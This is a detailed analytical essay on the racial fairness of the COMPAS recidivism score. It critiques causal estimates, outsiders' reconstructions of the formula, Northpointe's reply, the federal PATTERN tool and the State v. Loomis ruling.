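The weighting method estimates the average effect of race over everyone in the data. It gives more weight to people whose race is unusual for someone with their other characteristics. Suppose 45 per cent of the people in the data are Black, but 60 per cent of those under 25 are. Each young Black person gets a weight of 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and each young person of another race gets 0.55/0.40 = 1.375. After weighting, 45 per cent of the young people are Black, as in the whole data set, so age can no longer explain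 a difference in scores between the races. A regression on the weighted data then estimates the difference.

The matching method estimates the effect only for members of the protected group. It pairs each Black person with a similar person of another race and treats the other person's score as an estimate of what the Black person would have received if they were not Black. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used three versions. The first chooses the person with the closest estimated probability of being Black, given the recorded characteristics. The second does the same but drops pairs that are too far apart. The third also drops distant pairs, but chooses among the remaining candidates by comparing their characteristics directly.

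A causal forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly divides people by their characteristics to find groups in which race has a different relationship with the score, and the forest combines the trees' estimates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first removed the part of the score and the part of race that the other variables could predict, then measured how the remainders were related.

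| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.190 | 0.015 |
| Matching, closest probability | 0.159 | 0.016 |
| Matching, closest probability, distant pairs dropped | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Matching on characteristics, distant pairs dropped | 0.176 | 0.016 |
| Causal forest | 0.124 | 0.016 |

It is unclear what these numbers measure. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai read 0.19 as a score 19 per cent higher, but they don't state the unit. If the outcome was the decile, 0.19 means about a fifth of a decile, or 5 per cent of the average decile of 3.58. If the outcome was a high label, 0.19 means a difference of 19 percentage points in a linear regression, or odds 1.21 times as high in a logistic regression.

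The data also differ from those used to study residuals. The 60,789 observations pool the scales for general recidivism, violence and failure to appear, with about a third from each, so most people probably appear three times. If so, the standard errors are too small unless the analysis accounted for the repeated observations.

### Were other things equal?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for characteristics such as criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. However, the variables in their appendix do not include prior arrests, the current charge, income, education or home address. They include sex, year of birth, marital status, language, legal and custody status, the agency and type of assessment, and the recommended supervision level. Legal status partly indicates a person's record, since it identifies people who have violated probation, but it cannot distinguish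 someone with one prior arrest from someone with ten.

This omission probably makes the estimates too large, because priors raise the score and Black defendants in Broward County have more of them on average. Controlling for the supervision level could make the estimates too small. Agencies presumably base the recommended level partly on the scores, so people with the same level will tend to have similar scores. It is hard to say which error is larger.

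A more basic problem with the causal reading is that race is not an input to COMPAS, so two people with identical inputs get the same raw score whatever their race. An analysis that controlled for every input would find no effect of race. A positive estimate therefore shows that the list of controls is incomplete. Here it includes none of the general scale's main components, such as criminal history and drug involvement. Rudin and co-authors, who tried to reconstruct the formula, found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history.

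Race could affect the score through the inputs. If police arrest Black people more readily, for example, being Black leads to more recorded arrests and a higher score. Estimating the total effect of race requires a different analysis, one that does not control for things race may itself have affected, such as custody status, marital status or supervision level. The published estimates control for these things, so they leave out part of any total effect. They also do not isolate the direct effect of race, which is zero.

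Khademi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume no unmeasured confounding, and that nobody can fully verify this assumption from observational data. They recommend asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be to make the result statistically insignificant. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows how to calculate upper and lower bounds for this kind of effect when a relevant factor may be missing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report neither check in their appendix. They do report a calibration test for the causal forest, with a result of 0.98 where 1 is ideal, and conclude that the estimate is "likely correct". That test shows the forest's average estimate fits the data well, but it can't detect a missing variable.

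Khademi and Honavar's *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (2019), an earlier matching study of COMPAS, gave mixed results. It used 3,373 cases from ProPublica's violent recidivism file. With one form of matching, the odds of a prediction of reoffending were 1.87 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. With two of the matching methods, both of which dropped distant pairs, the difference was not statistically significant. Khademi and Honavar suspected that dropping these pairs had discarded important data. Part of the difference in the other analyses may instead have come from poor matches.

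### A higher score is not over-prediction

All of these estimates concern the score or label, not the residual. If one group has higher scores than another with the same recorded characteristics but also reoffends more often, the scores may be accurate. In Mase and colleagues' cohort Shapley results, the average attributions to race differ between Black and White defendants by 0.168 for the COMPAS label and by 0.080 for recorded reoffending. Recorded reoffending therefore matches almost half of the gap in the label, and only the rest appears in the residual.

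Cofone and Khern-am-nuai blur this distinction. They describe the 12 to 19 per cent as a gap in scores in one passage and as a gap in recidivism rates in another, where they treat it as a strong indication of bias in arrests. Only the first description fits the data because, as they note, the original dataset doesn't show who reoffended. The estimates are therefore not direct evidence about arrests after the assessment.

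They also argue that models like COMPAS amplify racial bias. In their data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. When they trained a logistic regression on the same data, it was 2.66 times as likely to class Black people as high risk as it was others. But the data contain COMPAS's outputs, not the records Northpointe used to build it, so the experiment shows what happens when another model imitates COMPAS. Rounding the new model's probabilities to "high" or "low" could account for much of the increase, just as it can create a gap in label residuals.

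### Is it unfair for race to matter through prior arrests?

Suppose the formula ignores race but uses prior arrests, which are more common among Black defendants. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means using a protected attribute to make a decision, from disparate impact, which means that an apparently neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The formula could have a disparate impact without involving disparate treatment.

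Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider COMPAS a case of disparate impact. In employment, housing and lending, a neutral rule with unequal effects can be unlawful unless there is a good enough business reason for it. They accept that this doctrine does not cover every kind of decision, but think its reasoning should guide policy on risk scores. They argue mainly that arrest records partly reflect police behaviour, so a formula based on them can give people higher scores for being policed more closely, and leaving race out of the formula does not correct this.

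*An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) presents a procedure that removes all information about race from the variables used for prediction, assuming that the distribution of risk is the same for every race. On the Broward County data, the procedure gives similar distributions of estimated risk for each race. If the assumption is true, any racial difference in the original predictions is an error, and the procedure removes it.

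Corbett-Davies and co-authors take the opposite view. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote them as arguing that Black defendants have higher scores partly because they are more likely to have prior arrests, which are a strong indicator of reoffending. On this view, priors are in the formula because they predict reoffending, and they would belong there even if they were equally common in every group. If Black defendants have more priors on average, removing the association between priors and race also means making a given number of priors count for less when the defendant is Black. Some people with a high risk of reoffending would then get low scores, which would put their potential victims in greater danger.

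Much of the disagreement is about how well arrests measure offending. If past arrests predict future ones mostly because of how police choose whom to watch, using priors punishes people for being watched, but if the main reason is behaviour, ignoring priors discards information about risk. Both explanations probably hold to some extent, and the balance may differ by offence, with drug arrests the weakest measure of offending.

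Emily Black and co-authors, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, offer a test that avoids part of this dispute. They argue that many different models usually predict an outcome about equally well, so developers should look for one with a smaller racial disparity. If a vendor could replace a proxy without losing accuracy, keeping the proxy would be hard to defend.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own experiment shows that reducing disparity can make a model miss many more of the people who are rearrested. They adjusted a model until it predicted low risk for almost the same share of Black people and others, then tested it on 1,244 people. Their tables fit the recorded rearrest rates only if "positive" means low risk, as they define it in their conclusion. On that reading, the adjusted model reached near equality by predicting low risk for about 98 per cent of both groups. It flagged only 20 of the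 441 people who were rearrested, compared with 210 before the adjustment.

They argue that such a loss of accuracy need not harm the public, because arrest data are biased against Black people. This bias could justify lowering some Black defendants' scores, but it doesn't explain why the model should also miss most of the rearrested people who were not Black. It flagged 55 of them before the adjustment and only 8 afterwards. Less extreme versions of the model lost less accuracy but left a larger gap between the groups.

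## What have outsiders learned about how COMPAS works, and what would more access add?

Northpointe keeps the weights in the COMPAS formula secret, so outsiders have had to infer the formula from the scores. They have learned a lot about how the score falls with age, but much less about the rest of the formula, because the public data lack most of the questionnaire answers it uses. More access would settle many questions about the formula, but fewer about whether the score is fair.

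### Isolating the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) made the most ambitious reconstruction in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They used raw scores instead of deciles and added probation records from the Broward County clerk to ProPublica's file. For the general recidivism scale, the combined data covered all four questionnaire items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

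Rudin and colleagues' method relies on the equation in Northpointe's manual. COMPAS adds up separate contributions, and only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. At any given age, the lowest possible score should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age whose other answers carry no risk. Rudin and colleagues plotted every raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points. If the reasoning is right, the edge shows what age contributes, and the distance between a person's score and the edge shows what everything else contributes.

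The reasoning requires four assumptions:

- At most ages, the data include at least one person with the lowest possible risk on everything except age.
- The raw score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input.
- No term other than the two for age can be negative.
- At any age, the lowest score goes to someone whose first arrest was at that age and whose other terms are all zero.

Rudin and colleagues could check the first assumption for criminal involvement, but not for work, education or substance abuse.

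If the formula simply multiplied each age by a weight, the edge would be a straight line, but it curves. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people whose recorded ages looked wrong, then fitted three straight segments to 100 people with no known risk factors apart from age. Their conjecture for the general scale is

$$f(\text{age}) = \begin{cases} -0.056 \times \text{age} - 0.181 & \text{up to } 33.27 \\ -0.033 \times \text{age} - 0.961 & \text{from } 33.27 \text{ to } 49.82 \\ -0.021 \times \text{age} - 1.534 & \text{above } 49.82. \end{cases}$$

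Going from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, which is almost three times the width of decile 5 on the composite norms. Going from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.21.

The edge is smooth and very few people fall below it, which is good evidence that age enters in roughly this way. But the edge may not isolate current age, because everyone on it has the same current age and age at first arrest, and it may show the combined effect of both. If so, subtracting it from the score of a 40-year-old first arrested at 18 would leave in whatever the early arrest added.

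### What race explains once age is removed

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age term from every raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. They used a linear model and three machine-learning methods that are more flexible. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) in raw-score points.

| Method | Error without race | Error with race |
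|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Adding race reduced the error by only 2 or 3 per cent. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the error comes from differences between individuals, which can hide a difference between groups. By a rough calculation, the improvement in the linear model corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 points between Black defendants and others with the same record, slightly more than the width of decile 5. This assumes that half the sample is Black and that race is unrelated to the other variables. The missing answers on work, education and substance abuse could easily produce such a gap, so it would not mean that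 race is an input.

The age curve does show a weakness in ProPublica's regression, which treated everyone aged 25 to 45 alike. In the reconstructed formula, the raw score falls by almost 0.9 points between those ages. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so part of the effect that ProPublica attributed to race could be due to age. In their 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues wrongly wrote that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the final version correctly describes the three age bands. They also found that a score based on age alone would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard.

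Criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained after the age term. Rudin and colleagues suggested that the score might instead depend heavily on survey answers, such as how hard a person thinks it is to get a job above the minimum wage, although they acknowledged that problems with their criminal history data might explain the result. They also found people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, but was in decile 1 on the violent scale. Without the inputs and the formula, outsiders cannot tell whether that score resulted from a typing error or a miscalculation, or was what Northpointe intended.

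### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. Rudin and colleagues quote their main objections in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the manual describes the formula informally for practitioners, and that a discussion of how COMPAS transforms its variables would be out of place there. Rudin and colleagues answered that the manual prints an equation, which any reader would take literally. They took Jackson and Mendoza's explanation as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had conjectured.

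Rudin and colleagues tested whether age affects the score in any further way by comparing models of the remainder with and without age, and found almost no difference in accuracy. Jackson and Mendoza also objected to this test, because both sets of models included age at first arrest. This criticism is fair because age at first arrest carries a lot of information about a person's age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

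The most consequential correction was to count arrests, as COMPAS does, instead of charges. When Rudin and colleagues made this change in their reconstruction, the lower edge of the plot against criminal involvement became clearer. They now think cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Their earlier finding of weak dependence may have come partly from using the wrong input.

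Jackson and Mendoza also repeated equivant's objection to describing COMPAS as a model with 137 variables, most of which are not used in the risk score. The number of variables affects estimates of how often errors occur. Rudin and colleagues argue that even a 1 per cent error rate would put multiple wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. If only 25 items affect the general score and errors are independent, about 22 per cent of people would still have an error in at least one of those items at that rate.

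In the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent scale uses at most 26 of the 137 variables, but argue that models with far fewer predict about as well. They question whether agencies should collect sensitive information, such as whether someone's mother was ever arrested, unless it is essential. They also report that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they welcome as a big change.

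### Modelling the scores and the outcomes

Outsiders can also study a secret formula by building a readable imitation of it. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained one model to predict the COMPAS score and another, using the same variables and people, to predict who reoffended. Each model is mainly a sum of curves, one for each variable, so an analyst can subtract one model's curves from the other's. If the score model adds more risk for a certain age than the outcome model does, COMPAS seems to overstate the risk at that age.

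This is closely related to residual attribution. Write $s_j$ for variable $j$'s contribution to the predicted score and $o_j$ for its contribution to the predicted outcome, on a common scale. Leaving out interactions between variables, the difference between the two predictions is

$$(o_0 - s_0) + \sum_j \big(o_j(x_j) - s_j(x_j)\big),$$

where $o_0$ and $s_0$ are constants. Each term is variable $j$'s share of the expected residual. Cohort Shapley also gives each variable its share of the outcome minus its share of the prediction, but calculates the shares from averages over matching people instead of fitted curves. Tan and colleagues used the full range of scores, so rounding to "yes" or "no" cannot explain their results.

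They first tried the method on tools whose workings they partly knew. It recovered the weights of a simple score for police stops in New York. For a Chicago police score, they supplied 16 variables, and the imitation gave no importance to the eight that the police said they had not used, including race and sex.

The results for COMPAS were mixed:

- **Priors.** The two models agreed about the effect of prior arrests over most of the range.
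- **Age.** They agreed between ages 20 and 70. At 18 and 19 the score model gave low risk, while the outcome model gave some of the highest.
- **Race.** The score model added more risk for Black defendants, and less for White defendants, than the outcomes justified.
- **Sex.** The score model overstated risk for women and understated it for men.

Tan and colleagues' findings for race and sex have the same direction as Mase and colleagues' attributions. Flores and colleagues found that race adds almost nothing once the decile is known, but they compared people with the same score, whereas Tan and colleagues compared people with the same recorded characteristics. Both results can hold if some COMPAS inputs raise the score without predicting rearrest. Deciles would then be partly noise, and the group with the higher base rate would tend to reoffend more at any given decile. This could offset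 a score that is too high for that group's recorded characteristics.

Rudin and colleagues reject this kind of analysis because the imitation lacks many inputs. If age is correlated with the missing survey answers, the age curve will include their effect and won't show how COMPAS itself uses age. The same applies to race. The imitation was also not very accurate. Its typical error was about two deciles, and random forests did no better.

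Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses a person's drug history, which also predicts rearrest, but the public file omits it, both models will make errors about the same people, so their errors should be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other tools they studied. Adding data on about 3,000 more people, who had scores but no recorded outcomes, reduced the typical error only from 2.00 to 1.98 deciles.

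The test can detect a missing input only if that input affects the score and predicts rearrest. It would not detect an input that raises scores without predicting rearrest, the kind an auditor would most like to find.

### What each kind of access would settle

The answers used to compute the general scale would probably be the most useful addition to the public file. An analyst could match defendants on drug involvement and criminal associates, then see how much of the residual is still attributed to race. The analyst could also work out much of the formula. If the score is a simple sum, records from a few thousand people should be enough to estimate its terms accurately. The main objection to publishing the answers is privacy, since some of the questions concern defendants' relatives. However, a county could let researchers analyse the answers without releasing them.

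Counties may already be able to provide more than this. Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using the tools has full access to the risk variables, the logic and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues object that this does not help the person being scored. But if Jackson and Mendoza are right, an independent audit may depend as much on the agency's cooperation as on the company's. In a 2026 university study, Severson analysed four years of records from the New Mexico jail. Jackson and Mendoza, presumably the same company researchers, carried out the jail's previous validation in 2020.

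The formula would show how COMPAS uses age and whether any input is an obvious proxy for race. Together with a defendant's answers, it would let a lawyer recompute the score and catch mistakes like those that may have occurred in Broward County. It would not show whether the predictions are too high for any group, because that depends on what people later do.

An auditor who could submit invented cases could learn what each answer does without seeing the formula, by changing one answer at a time. This could also distinguish between formulas that agree on every label in a dataset. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a cruder attempt by a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who looked at other prisoners' COMPAS reports. He noticed that some men with recent violent behaviour had low scores for prison misconduct when their evaluators had answered "no" to a question about it. In July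 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high score on that scale. Comparing real prisoners is unreliable because they differ in many ways. An auditor using invented cases could change one answer and hold everything else fixed.

With Northpointe's development data, an analyst could determine where the weights came from, including which people the company studied, what it counted as reoffending, and whether it could have used fewer inputs without losing accuracy. The analyst could also retrain the model under different assumptions.

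### Separating errors in inputs from errors in outcomes

A simulation in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software package, shows why retraining is useful. It has 10,000 loan applicants, about half of them women. The true default rate is the same for women and men, so any difference in their average predicted risk must come from an error.

In one version, the lender's data understate women's incomes. The model then predicts higher risk for women, and SHAP attributes the difference to reported income. In another, the records omit some of women's defaults. At first this causes no difference in predicted risk between the sexes, because none of the inputs is closely related to sex. Once the model also has a score for purchases of a certain brand, which is correlated with sex, it reproduces the error through that score. SHAP then attributes the difference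 to the brand score, although the lender measured it correctly.

The final versions combine missing defaults with an error in women's job histories. The two errors cancel out in the average prediction, but SHAP shows the first in the brand score's share and the second in job history's share. Retraining the model with sex as an input moves the brand score's share to sex and leaves job history's share unchanged. The tutorial interprets the share that moved as the result of errors in the recorded outcomes, and the share that stayed as the result of an error in the input.

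The same experiment on COMPAS would require the development data, and its results would be harder to interpret. The simulation works because women and men default equally often by design. If offending differs between racial groups for reasons the inputs do not capture, a model retrained with race would attribute that difference to race, along with any error in the arrest records. Separating the difference from the error would still require a better measure of offending than arrests.

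### PATTERN, a tool with published scoring

PATTERN, the risk tool of the US federal prison system, is more open than COMPAS. The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to create the tool, publish it and review it every year, and anyone can look up the items and the points for each answer. Prisoners in the minimum- and low-risk categories can earn an extra five days of credit towards release for every 30 days of programmes.

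The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. It counts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years as general recidivism. The table shows the results for men, with medium and high risk combined as "higher risk". Each residual is the recidivism rate minus the share classed as higher risk.

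| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 43.2% | 50.0% | 42.3% | 72.4% | 27.7% |
| Classed as higher risk | 38.0% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.3% | 26.0% |
| Average label residual | +0.052 | −0.091 | +0.031 | +0.071 | +0.017 |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |

As with COMPAS, PATTERN's labels over-predict for Black men and under-predict for White men. But PATTERN also fails the test that COMPAS roughly passed. Black men were more than 6 per cent less likely to reoffend than White men with the same score, and this gap has grown since earlier reviews. For Hispanic men the difference was just over 4 per cent, and for Native American men PATTERN under-predicted. Rounding cannot explain these differences, because they are between people with the same score.

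Access to PATTERN's data and code helped independent reviewers find errors in its scoring, which led the Justice Department to rebuild the tool. The new version neither worsened nor solved the racial differences. The department has since changed the cutoffs between risk categories, which reduced the tool's racial impact, and the prison system is working on a measure of reconviction that might replace rearrest. None of this has yet eliminated the over-prediction. Publication can also fall behind. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no PATTERN review newer than the one from August 2024.

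### State v. Loomis

Defendants have sought access to COMPAS through the courts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS score in sentencing when the defendant could not see how the software had calculated it. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and a risk assessment that put him at high risk of reoffending.

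Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check how COMPAS weighed the factors. His expert witness added that the judge did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin or another state. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, and the court said he could have disputed any of the answers or argued that the score was wrong.

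That answer is only partial, because Loomis could correct a miscounted arrest but could not show that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight or added up the points incorrectly. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, observes that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. A judge who doesn't know how much a defendant's record contributed to the score could easily count that record twice.

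The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

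It also required a written warning in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must tell judges that:

- the company has withheld how COMPAS weighs the factors and determines the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately classes minority offenders as higher risk;
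- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no study had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular updating as populations change;
- the Department of Corrections was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders gives a judge little to act on. A judge can't tell from it whether COMPAS overestimates these offenders' risk or only gives them high scores more often, or how much to adjust a score, if at all.

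The two sides in Loomis's case disagreed about how COMPAS uses sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it scored men and women the same way, then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. The court decided that using sex made the tool more accurate and was acceptable either way, so it never established which account was right. Anyone with access to the formula and the norm tables could have determined this.
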